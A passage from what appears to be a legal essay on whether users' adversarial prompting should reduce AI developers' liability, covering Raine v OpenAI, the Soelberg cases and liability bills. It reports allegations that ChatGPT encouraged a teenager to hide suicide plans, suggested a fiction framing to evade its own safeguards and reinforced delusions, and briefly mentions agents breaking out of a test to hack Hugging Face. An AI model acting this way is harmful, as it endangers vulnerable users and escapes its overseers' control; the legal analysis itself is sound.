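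OpenAI's point about warnings has considerable support. American courts do not generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's crimes. In the best-known exception, *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that the therapist's relationship with his patient could create a duty to protect her. Not every state followed that decision, and a company with hundreds of millions of users has a much weaker relationship with each of them than a therapist has with a patient.

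OpenAI can also reasonably argue that it didn't know about the threat. The psychologist heard his patient's threat, whereas a conversation with ChatGPT may be stored without any employee reading it. This argument would be weaker if the company's automated screening had flagged the gunman or if somebody had reported him. The woman who says she reported a man to OpenAI for using ChatGPT to defame her has a stronger case on this point.

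A company can also be careless in ways other than failing to warn. The widow also blames what ChatGPT told the gunman, and a company that puts a product on the market owes duties that a bystander does not. In *McCain v Florida Power Corp* (1992), Florida's Supreme Court held that a person whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others generally has a duty to take care. It might be enough for the widow to show that some users would predictably ask for help with violence. She would not have to show that OpenAI could have predicted this man's plan.

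She would still have to prove that ChatGPT's answers made a difference. If it gave the gunman only facts he could have found in a minute with a search engine, he would probably have carried out the attack anyway. Her case would depend more on the kind of answer he got than on how wicked he was, and it would be much stronger if ChatGPT encouraged him or helped him solve a problem that might have stopped him.

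In October the widow also told the court that the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, does not protect OpenAI from her claim, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If a court decided that ChatGPT's answers were protected speech, her claim could fail even if OpenAI had foreseen the shooting. OpenAI's protection would then depend on what ChatGPT produced, regardless of the gunman's guilt.

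If OpenAI is liable, Florida law may prevent it from using the gunman's guilt to reduce what it owes. The state normally makes each wrongdoer pay only his own share. But in *Merrill Crossings v McDonald* (1997), after a gunman shot a man in a shop's car park, Florida's Supreme Court refused to let businesses with poor security shift part of the loss to the gunman. In 2023 the legislature changed this rule for property owners and operators. The widow is not suing OpenAI as the owner of the shooting site, so the older rule probably still applies to her claim.

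### A careful developer and a determined criminal

A user's manipulation might give the developer an excuse, but the victim in these cases is a third party who provoked no one. In the old murder cases, the accused could at least say that the person he killed had wronged him. The user's guilt is a good reason to make him pay, and to let the developer recover from him what it has paid the victim, but it is much harder to see why his guilt should reduce the victim's compensation.

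The case for a reduction is strongest when the developer has done almost everything right. Suppose a company tests its image model for months, screens every request and employs people to look for abuse. A man spends six weeks defeating these safeguards under 20 false names and makes degrading images of a colleague. The court finds that the company's one small lapse was taking four days to review an alert it should have reviewed in two. The jury puts 99% of the fault on the man, who has no money. Under section 14, the company might have to pay all of the damages.

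In *Walt Disney World Co v Wood* (1987), a woman was hurt when her fiancé rammed her car on a Disney ride. The jury found him 85% at fault, her 14% and Disney 1%, but Florida's Supreme Court upheld a judgment that made Disney pay 86% of her damages. Many people thought this unfair, and Florida later abolished joint liability in most cases.

The colleague's claim might fail completely. If the alert could not have led the company to the man in time, the lapse did not cause her injury. If a careful company might also have taken four days, there was no lapse. The man's cunning can therefore reduce the company's liability to nothing, but only by showing that the company was not careless or could not have stopped him. It does not reduce the liability of a company whose carelessness caused the injury.

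If the lapse was careless and made the difference, somebody has to bear the share that the man cannot pay. The colleague did nothing wrong, and the company could more easily have inspected the safeguards or insured against their failure. Making the company pay is harsh, but less harsh than leaving her with the loss. This argument is weaker if the developer is a volunteer who released a free model and would be ruined by one judgment, and a legislature could reasonably limit what such a person owes.

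Any such limit should depend on how careless the developer was, not on the percentage of blame a jury assigns it. Percentages add up to 100, so a developer's share shrinks as the user's conduct gets worse. Suppose two companies make the same mistake in testing. A prankster exploits the first company's mistake to embarrass a colleague, and a stalker exploits the second's to terrorise his former wife. A jury would probably put more of the blame on the stalker than on the prankster. If each company owed only its own share, the second would pay a smaller part of a much more serious loss, even though the two were equally careless.

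## When the user is the person harmed

The stalker's former wife should be compensated in full largely because she never typed a prompt. Adam Raine, however, typed thousands of prompts to ChatGPT over several months before he killed himself in California in April 2025, aged 16. His parents are suing OpenAI over his death. OpenAI says he misused its product, so it is blaming the person who died, as defendants who pleaded provocation did.

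### *Raine v. OpenAI*

According to the *First Amended Complaint* that Edelson PC filed for Adam's parents, he began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with schoolwork. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that it validated those thoughts, drew him away from his family and later discussed suicide methods with him. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep his plans from his family.

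The parents put much of the blame on decisions by OpenAI's staff. They say ChatGPT originally had instructions to refuse outright when users raised self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI allegedly told ChatGPT to make such users "feel heard and understood" and never to end the conversation, but also not to encourage self-harm. Five days later it released GPT-4o, the model Adam used. In February 2025, the company allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

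The first change is easier to defend than the parents suggest, since a flat refusal may leave a distressed teenager with nobody to talk to. The second change didn't necessarily cause the increase in Adam's use, because he may have been getting worse for other reasons. But OpenAI chose to make both changes, and it made the first months before Adam became a regular user.

His parents also say that OpenAI could have detected and stopped the conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their allegation that the company already used technology of this kind to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm.

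The parents are suing for strict product liability and negligence, among other claims, and want an injunction as well as damages. They seek damages for their own loss and, on Adam's behalf, for what he could have claimed himself. In California, a dead person's share of the fault reduces both kinds of damages, so any reduction for Adam's conduct would fall on his parents.

### OpenAI's answer

In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that, to the extent anything could be called the cause of Adam's death, the causes included his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*. The wording is less revealing than it looks, because defendants in California can lose a defence that they leave out of their answer, so their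 lawyers tend to list every defence available.

The facts behind the list matter more. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. It argues that a full reading of the conversations shows that his death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the filing). OpenAI also says that Adam broke its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm and getting round its safeguards.

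OpenAI's point about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts is serious, because suicide seldom has a single cause. If Adam would have died when he did without ChatGPT, OpenAI did not cause his death, however bad its safeguards were. OpenAI can argue this without blaming him. But the same evidence undermines its complaint about misuse, because the more ill OpenAI shows Adam to have been, the less reason a jury has to treat his prompts as the free choices of someone who should have known better.

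The 100 directions to seek help are evidence that OpenAI took some care, and no chatbot can make a user ring a helpline. Like Joel's 30 refusals, they also suggest that the system had detected signs of danger and carried on. The number is hard to judge without knowing how many of Adam's messages called for a direction to seek help, or what else ChatGPT wrote in the same answers. His parents' lawyers were selective too. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, noted in Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* that they quoted none of ChatGPT's attempts to send Adam to other people for help, though he was sure there had been many.

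Ball also pointed out that, by the parents' own account, Adam regularly got round the safeguards by saying his questions were for fiction. This is adversarial prompting. But the *New York Times* reported that he got the idea from ChatGPT, which had told him it could discuss the subject for a piece of writing. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot for hours may therefore weaken the safeguards without meaning to.

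"Unforeseeable" is the least convincing word on OpenAI's list, because the company had a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse defeats a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. Less extraordinary misuse can still reduce damages through comparative fault, which is probably the most OpenAI can hope for from this part of its defence.

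### Breaking the terms of use

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". This overstates the case, since by the parents' own account OpenAI had told the model not to encourage self-harm. But it is fair to ask why a breach of the terms of use should affect what OpenAI owes.

If OpenAI relies on the terms as a contract, Adam's age is a problem. California lets people cancel most contracts they made as minors, and if a minor dies, his heirs can cancel them. OpenAI only draws attention to Adam's age when it objects that he had no parental permission. Ball thought a judge might go further and strike down the clause in the terms that limits OpenAI's liability, which would worry every company with a similar clause.

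OpenAI could instead treat the terms as a warning that Adam ignored, but that is a poor argument here. Few people read terms of use, and a rule against suicide is unlikely to deter someone who is suicidal. The argument would be reasonable against, say, an adult who poisoned himself after dismissing an on-screen notice that the chatbot could not reliably identify mushrooms. The permission rule would help OpenAI more if the company had checked whether users were children. The Raines want the court to order age verification and parental controls.

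### The coordinated cases

A jury is unlikely to consider any of this soon. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped *Raine* with 11 other suits as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). Murphy paused all 12 cases until a coordinating judge took over.

By December, 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). He does not seem to have ruled on the misuse defence or set a trial date.

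A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI describes it as "a software-based service", and service providers usually escape the strict liability that product makers face. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that, in a similar case against Character.AI, a federal court in Florida treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. Even if OpenAI wins this point, the families can still sue for negligence, and OpenAI can still ask the court to reduce any damages for comparative fault.

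The lawyers who asked for coordination expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in all eight of the original cases, but the misuse defence fits some of those cases better than others. Zane Shamblin, 23, told ChatGPT on the morning of his death that it was time to end his life. ChatGPT replied with a farewell, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). He did not disguise anything in that message, whatever OpenAI says about his earlier conversations.

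Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, had also openly asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, his family alleges. They say that after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas he had not asked about. His father told KQED that it had made Mathias believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026). If this is right, ChatGPT influenced Mathias more than he influenced it, and OpenAI cannot plausibly claim that he provoked anything.

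State governments can sue without centring the case on any one user's behaviour. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general brought separate suits accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. The examples include ChatGPT failing to discourage suicide. If OpenAI misled parents about the risks, it did so even if a teenager falsely claimed to be writing a story.

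### Which criticisms carry over

Critics of the provocation defence complained that a killer could accuse a victim who was dead and could not answer. The complaint applies less strongly to *Raine* because Adam's messages survive, but only he could have told a jury what he meant by them. When he wrote that a question was for a story, he may have been tricking the chatbot, or he may have been giving it a chance to notice that there was no story.

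His most private thoughts have also become evidence about whether he was to blame. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, which limits the intrusion, and his parents had already quoted many of the messages because they could hardly have sued without doing so.

This criticism is weaker when the user survives. In July 2026 a Californian with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. OpenAI may well argue that he, too, misused ChatGPT, but he can explain to a jury what he was thinking.

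Critics of the provocation defence complained that it treated a wife's lawful choices as partly deserving violence, and the same complaint applies to some of OpenAI's points. Confiding in a chatbot is not a wrong, and using one at 16 without permission is barely one. Lying to get round a safeguard is at least a breach of a reasonable rule. But OpenAI doesn't need to show that Adam wronged it, because comparative fault depends on whether he took reasonable care of himself. That question is less insulting than whether he deserved what happened, though in a case of suicide it can be just as painful for a family to hear.

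A jury that measured fault by persistence could unfairly put the most blame on users in the worst distress, because they may send the most messages and try hardest to get an answer. The criticism that the provocation defence suited men's anger better than women's fear has no obvious counterpart here.

OpenAI does not claim that it lost its temper, so it avoids one of the strongest objections to the old provocation defence. But loss of temper was also the defence's main reason for leniency, so OpenAI cannot rely on that reason.

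Critics also objected to what a manslaughter verdict implied about the victim. Comparative fault need not imply anything similar, because courts apply it to ordinary carelessness. In *Daly v General Motors* (1978), which extended the rule to strict product liability in California, a driver died after being thrown from a car with an allegedly defective door latch. Evidence suggested that he had been drinking and had not fastened his seat belt. Reducing his family's damages would not have implied that he deserved to die, or that selling a defective car was a less serious wrong. A successful provocation defence, by contrast, reduced the killer's crime from murder to manslaughter.

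The rule may still shift a trial's focus to the lives of the victim and his family. Edelson complained that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else". Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that lawyers in similar litigation against social media companies argued in September 2026 over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the homes of the teenagers who are suing. Such evidence can be relevant, since violence at home might explain a teenager's distress better than an app does. But a company could also use it to make a jury think less of the family. Ramage's jurors never heard about the violence that would have helped to answer his accusations. In these cases, jurors may hear a great deal about a family's troubles and give too little attention to the company's decisions.

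### Age, illness and the duty to prevent self-harm

Negligence law would limit any reduction for Adam's conduct, because a jury would compare him with a reasonably careful person of his own age, intelligence and experience. Lord Diplock made a similar allowance for the 15-year-old Camplin, though in that case it helped the killer rather than the person who died.

The user's age will not help every family's case. In five of the eight original cases the user had died, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives their ages as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. For the three adults, illness is likely to matter more than age.

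American courts generally make no allowance for mental illness when an ill person injures somebody else, but many are more lenient when the ill person is the one claiming damages. In England, the House of Lords halved the damages in *Reeves*, where the detainee who killed himself had been of sound mind. It did not reduce the damages in *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a claim by the widow of a man who became severely depressed after an accident at work for which his employer was responsible, and later killed himself.

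Adam's case falls between these two. OpenAI did not cause the suicidal thoughts he had before he used ChatGPT, so it is not in the position of Corr's employer. But if ChatGPT made those thoughts worse, as his parents allege, some of the conduct OpenAI calls misuse resulted from the harm they are suing over. Reducing their damages for that conduct would be circular.

A stronger limit applies to defendants whose job includes protecting people from themselves. In *Cowan v Doering* (1988), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use a suicidal patient's self-injury to reduce her damages, because its duty to her included preventing that injury. The duty would be worth much less if she could lose compensation for doing what the staff were supposed to guard against.

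OpenAI can reasonably reply that it does not run a hospital. In *Nally v Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no legal duty to prevent the suicide of a young man they had counselled. The counsellors knew him personally, whereas OpenAI's staff may never have read Adam's conversations. Treating OpenAI like a psychiatric ward would also give it a reason to cut off anyone who mentioned being unhappy.

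But *Nally* was mainly about people who failed to get someone help. Adam's parents allege that OpenAI designed a product that made him worse and that its systems tracked his decline without stopping it. If they prove the second allegation, it becomes reasonable to compare OpenAI with a hospital from the point when its systems detected the danger. A jury might fairly put a small share of the fault on a 16-year-old who kept deceiving a chatbot before that point. But his later attempts to get round the safeguards would be a symptom of the danger OpenAI already knew about, and it would be wrong to reduce his parents' damages because of them.

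### The Soelberg cases

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut on 5 August 2025. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT, which allegedly reinforced his belief that his family and friends were spying on him and trying to kill him. There are separate lawsuits over the two deaths.

Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in a California state court in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). That suit is now one of the coordinated cases. Eighteen days later, Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second suit because of the first. He refused in April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal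 wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He has not decided whether OpenAI is liable.

The chatbot is the provoker in The Answer San Diego's headline about this ruling, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Neither estate accuses Soelberg of manipulating ChatGPT. They say he told it what he believed and it agreed with him, so OpenAI would have trouble arguing that he defeated a safeguard. The company could more easily argue that he was already ill. His estate's lawyers, Hagens Berman, come close to conceding this when they describe "a delusional world that Mr. Soelberg was more than ready to believe".

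Adams's claim is like Ruth's. Adams typed nothing and her son killed her, so OpenAI can blame him but not her. If *Weidenfeller* applies, his share of the fault could greatly reduce her estate's damages for non-financial loss. When the estate sued, it also complained that OpenAI had refused to hand over the full history of Soelberg's conversations. Here the victim's family wanted access to a dead user's chats, whereas the usual worry is that a company will expose them.

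Soelberg's claim is much less sympathetic, because he killed someone. Many courts are reluctant to compensate people for the consequences of their own crimes. In *Gray v Thames Trains* (2009), a man developed post-traumatic stress disorder after a rail crash caused by the defendants' negligence, and later killed a stranger. The House of Lords held that he could not recover losses from his conviction and detention. But Soelberg's estate is suing over his death, not over a punishment for killing his mother. If ChatGPT contributed to both deaths by deepening the same delusions, the fact that he killed her first does not show that he was to blame for killing himself.

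His illness may count differently in the two cases. If the courts follow the usual American approach, a jury hearing his mother's claim would judge his conduct as if he had been well, and could put most of the fault on him. A jury hearing his own claim might treat the delusions as a reason not to blame him. The usual approach is meant to protect victims by making ill people pay for the harm they do. It could have the opposite effect in Adams's claim, because assigning more of the fault to her son leaves less for OpenAI, which is far more likely to be able to pay.

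Seeborg also pointed out that a claim for failure to warn depends on which risks the company knew about, and OpenAI may have known more about users harming themselves than about users attacking other people. Its rules dealt with self-harm at least a year before these deaths. Soelberg's estate might therefore prove that OpenAI should have foreseen his death, while his mother's estate fails to prove the same about hers, even though she, unlike him, had done nothing wrong.

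## Should adversarial prompting reduce what a developer owes?

Under existing law, a developer sometimes owes less because of what a user did. Legislatures could expand or remove these reductions, so it matters whether a user's manipulation justifies them.

### The case for a reduction

The simplest argument for reducing what a developer owes is that a deliberate wrongdoer deserves more of the blame than a careless one. A man who spends a week tricking a chatbot into helping him attack his neighbour has behaved far worse than an engineer who failed to anticipate the trick. That is a good reason to make him pay damages first, but it does not make the engineer's testing any less careless.

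Developers also argue that the maker of a general tool cannot prevent every misuse. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) compares AI with the telephone network and the electricity grid. People who are cheated over the phone cannot sue the phone company. Ball thinks AI developers especially need protection, because intelligence is involved in everything people do and it is hard to name a misuse that a developer could not have foreseen. He imagines a world in which humans have the minds of apes until somebody finds a spring whose water makes them intelligent, and he asks whether the person who sells the water should be liable for everything people then do with their intelligence.

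Ramakrishnan gives more ordinary examples. A model might teach a beginner to program well enough to break into a crypto wallet, or help someone send emails faster and so spread malware. It would be odd to hold the developer liable merely for releasing a useful model.

In these examples, however, nobody has defeated a safeguard. The programming lessons were harmless, and the student decided afterwards to steal. Adversarial prompting produces output that the developer had already decided its model should refuse to give, so the developer can hardly say that it was impossible to identify the misuse in advance. The comparison with a phone company is also weak here, because a phone company carries a fraudster's words without writing them.

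Another argument is that heavy liability would restrict useful systems. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer does not receive all the benefits of its model, so it will be too cautious if it must pay for all the harm. Suppose people ask a chatbot about safe doses of a common medicine. A developer that must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm will train the model to "clam up" far too often. A general subsidy would not solve this, because the developer would still have the same reason to avoid that answer.

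Ramakrishnan uses this argument to support negligence over strict liability. Under negligence, the developer pays only if its decision to give the answer was unjustified. He calls the view that developers should owe nothing for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". A careful developer does not need reduced liability under a negligence rule, although it may still have to pay lawyers to prove that it was careful. He suggests that judges could reduce that cost by dismissing many weak claims early.

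The law should deter users from manipulating models, but reducing what developers owe does not do that. Users who have no money or who use a false name have little reason to fear a civil judgment. Criminal charges and suspended accounts are more likely to stop them. Pearson, in *Whodunit?*, a student comment in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, would protect users from claims over careless use but leave deliberate or reckless users liable. That would aim the deterrent at the right users without reducing what developers owe.

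### Dean Ball's proposal

Ball would protect developers from tort claims for harm resulting from other people's misuse of their models, but only if they joined a private body that sets safety and security standards. A government commission would license these bodies. Joining one would be voluntary, but a developer that joined would have to meet the body's standards and pass an audit every year.

The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if it broke the rules and the private body withdrew its certificate. The commission could also revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations, and every company that body had certified would then lose its protection. Ball includes this threat to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body.

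The protection would not cover claims under consumer protection or civil rights statutes, or harm from a company's own use of its models. It would not have helped OpenAI after its agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face.

One attraction of the proposal is that auditors would inspect safeguards before anyone was hurt, whereas a jury with no technical training looks at them years later. Ball also reports that only about half of what American tort defendants pay reaches victims, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs. He cites an estimate of 85% for the federal vaccine injury compensation programme.

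But the vaccine programme pays the people it stops from suing, and Ball's outline contains no fund for victims of misuse. A certified developer would also keep its protection despite ordinary carelessness. If its staff carelessly ignored an alert and a user then injured Ruth, she would get nothing from the developer. An annual audit might easily miss one neglected alert.

Ball suggests some milder versions. The protection might apply only below a certain level of harm, such as $500 million of property damage. Developers would still have a reason to prevent disasters, but Ruth's claim is far below the limit and would be barred. In another version, a court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. This is fairer to claimants, because they already have to prove carelessness in a negligence case and the presumption would burden them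 much less than a ban on suing. For the same reason, it protects developers less, and Ball accepts that some might not join.

### The case against a reduction

Among millions of users, a few are certain to attack the safeguards, despite terms of use or appeals to conscience. A developer can stop thousands of these attempts with one change to its model. On this view, the law should put the cost of misuse on developers because they can reduce it at the least expense. Workers' compensation is a precedent. When American states made employers pay for workplace injuries even if the worker had been careless, employers had a strong reason to fit guards to their machines. They could still keep their factories open, and a developer whose model does more good than harm could likewise raise its prices and continue operating.

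The developer can reply that carelessness and malice are different problems. A machine guard keeps working because workers are not trying to defeat it, but an attacker studies a safeguard and changes his approach. He would also lose nothing by stopping. Even workers' compensation generally excludes people who injure themselves on purpose.

This reply is good when the attacker is ingenious and patient, but poor when he simply rewords his request, as xAI says Terry Harwood did. A developer that runs its own model also has options that a chainsaw maker lacks. Ramakrishnan notes that it can watch for attempts to get round safeguards, check users' ages or professions, correct the model after release and cut off access.

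Opponents of a reduction also point out that most users cannot pay for serious harm. Developers can answer that being able to pay is not a reason to be held liable. Ball gives the example of Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built with models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If Manus harmed someone, an American claimant's easiest target would be Anthropic, however little it had contributed. This is a fair objection to suing a company that was not careless. But once a court has found that the company's carelessness caused the injury, either the company or the victim has to bear any share the user does not pay.

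Ramakrishnan thinks developers may struggle to insure against misuse because people can misuse a general model in so many ways. That might justify a legal cap on a developer's liability for one disaster, or public compensation for losses above the cap. Neither measure should depend on how badly the user behaved.

Developers also test for these attacks, so they cannot be surprised when one succeeds. In 2023 several leading companies promised the White House that they would test their models for misuse. Ramakrishnan quotes a 2025 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute found weaknesses in every system it tested, although the best-protected models took longer to break. If courts use a company's tests as evidence against it, though, the company may prefer not to run them. Ramakrishnan also expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and concludes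 that the government or independent experts must check their work. Reducing liability for unexpected attacks could give companies another reason not to look for them.

The last objection is that a discount would reward weak safeguards. Suppose a better filter would cost a developer $2 million a year and prevent ten injuries a year, each causing a loss of $1 million. If the developer must pay for those injuries in full, the filter saves it $8 million a year. But if each wrongdoer owes only its own share and juries put 90% of the fault on users, the injuries cost the developer $1 million a year. The developer would then save $1 million a year by leaving out the filter, even though leaving it out would be careless.

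Developers can reply that regulators and customers also pressure them to buy the filter. That pressure helps least when the people at risk have never used the product.

### Weighing the user and the developer together

If a court divides a loss between a user and a developer, it needs a way to compare their conduct. Yao would look closely at the product's design and the user's choices. A lawyer who ignores a clear instruction to check an AI system's citations takes on more of the fault, and so may a user who knowingly lets an agent act without asking first. But that permission must be informed and specific. A user who allows an agent to send replies has not allowed it to invent defamatory claims. If logs are missing, Yao would let the court draw conclusions against the company that controlled them.

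In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose diagramming how developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users each contributed to the harm. They would treat the system's safeguards as evidence of how much care the people behind it took. This suits adversarial prompting because the court would have to examine the safeguards as well as the person who defeated them.

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that human and AI contributions can become impossible to separate, and recommends strict or no-fault schemes instead of dividing responsibility by who caused what. This objection is strong for a research agent that picks its own sources and methods, but weaker for adversarial prompting, where a complete log shows what the user typed and how often the model refused. A jury would still have to decide whether 30 attempts make the user 60% or 90% responsible,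 but that depends more on judgement than on evidence.

### Four stages at which manipulation could count

A user's conduct could affect whether the developer is liable, how a court divides the compensation, how severely it punishes the developer, and what the developer can recover from the user. A different person loses from a reduction at each stage.

| Stage | What the manipulation may show | Who bears the cost if the developer pays less |
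|---|---|---|
| Liability | A careful developer could not have prevented the harm | The injured person |
| Division of compensation | The user deserves a larger share | The user if he can pay; otherwise the injured person, unless the developer must cover his share |
| Punitive damages or fines | The developer's conduct was less serious | The claimant, who keeps full compensation, or the public purse |
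| Developer's claim against the user | The user should reimburse the developer | The user |

Courts should consider a user's manipulation of the model at the liability stage, as evidence that reasonable safeguards would not have stopped the attack. This can leave an innocent victim without compensation, which is harsh, but negligence law accepts that result whenever the only person at fault cannot pay.

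At the second stage, reducing what the developer owes is reasonable only when the injured person manipulated the model. Even then, the amount should not be reduced for what a person in crisis did after the developer had detected the danger. If someone else was injured, the developer should pay in full and then recover the money from the user on the ground that he was at fault.

The Australian move to consider provocation in sentencing rather than in deciding guilt gives some support to considering a user's manipulation of the AI when a court sets punitive damages or a regulator sets a fine. The developer would still be fully liable, just as a provoked killer is still guilty of murder, and only the punishment would change.

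The analogy should not extend to compensation merely because courts calculate it after deciding liability, since smaller damages would leave Ruth with less money. The Australian reforms show where mitigation might fit, but they do not justify it. Manipulation should count only if it shows that the safeguard was hard to defeat, because the user did not provoke the developer's staff into anything.

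### A narrow rule for penalties

The limits that courts and legislatures placed on provocation suggest how a narrow rule might work. A court or regulator could reduce punitive damages, a fine or another penalty if the developer proved all of the following:

1. A user deliberately got round a safeguard that normally worked.
2. Neither the company nor its model had encouraged the conduct.
3. The method was not simple, and the developer did not know about it and would not have found it through reasonable testing. If the developer did know, it had not yet had a reasonable time to respond.
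4. The safeguards as a whole, including monitoring and the handling of complaints, were reasonable for the risk.

The rule would never reduce compensation for someone who took no part in the prompting. Because the developer holds most of the evidence, it would bear the burden of proof, as defendants who plead provocation do in Queensland.

The condition about encouragement has to be broader than the New South Wales rule it is based on, which applies only to killers who encouraged the provocation to get an excuse for violence. No company encourages misuse to get a smaller fine, so the condition should cover cases where a chief executive promotes a risky use, as Musk did with Grok's bikini pictures, or where a chatbot suggests how to get round its own rules, as ChatGPT reportedly did with Adam Raine.

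Developers would look for loopholes. A company might add a flimsy refusal to a dangerous feature so that it could call every user who got through an attacker, which is why the rule requires a safeguard that normally works. It might also avoid testing so that every attack came as a surprise, so what reasonable testing would have found also counts under the rule. A company that tests thoroughly could face greater liability because it will know about more attacks than its rivals. Allowing it time to respond protects it if it acts on what it finds.

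"Simple" is the easiest word to abuse, since any company can call an attack sophisticated. A court could check by asking an independent tester with no special training to repeat the attack. Joel's 30 rewordings would count as simple, and so would an elaborate attack that anyone could copy from a website. Ines's case would not reduce what the developer owes either, because developers know how easily users can strip the refusals from a downloadable model. Ball complains that liability for such models amounts to strict liability, since a developer could always have been safer by keeping the model on its own computers. The rule does not make that problem worse, because it only denies the developer a reduction.

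A more serious difficulty is that the rule would seldom make a difference. A developer that met every condition would usually not have been negligent, let alone have behaved badly enough to deserve punitive damages. If legislators dropped the condition about reasonable safeguards, the rule would apply more often, but companies would benefit from the weaknesses that users exploited. The rule is useful mainly where a company can owe a penalty without having been negligent, as xAI can under the Dutch order.

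### Pending bills

Most of the recent American proposals would extend developers' liability. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (October 2026) reported that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland also expected conflicts over who would pay. None of the bills below seems to have become law, and none seems to reduce liability specifically for adversarial prompting.

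New Jersey bill A5607 would treat chatbots as products and make providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. The state's Assembly received it on 5 October, and it was still in committee in mid-November (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Because reasonable care would be no defence, developers would have much more reason to argue about what the user did. The bill would also generally bar companies from keeping chat logs for more than two years. A court should not hold missing logs against a company that was legally required to delete them.

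Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. It is meant to help people in Ruth's position, who never used the system.

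Another Senate proposal would let claimants sue developers for negligence and under strict liability. A deployer who intentionally misused a product would count as a developer, and each could have to pay the whole loss if both had contributed to it. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable. The proposal would punish misuse without reducing what the victim could collect from the original developer.

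The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, might even help the person who misused the system. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary defines a deployer as anyone who "uses or operates" a covered product, including for personal use. Read literally, that definition covers an ordinary chatbot user. Deployers could be liable for misuse, but they could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A malicious user could then try to have the claim against them dismissed, leaving the developer liable. Congress could prevent this by denying dismissal to anyone who deliberately misused the product.

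Fewer proposals would limit liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 RISE Act would give developers immunity when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. PYMNTS reports that a developer would first have to publish key design specifications and a model card, a document describing the model. Like Ball's proposal, the bill limits liability in return for openness, but it would give little protection to a developer whose chatbot had helped a stalker.

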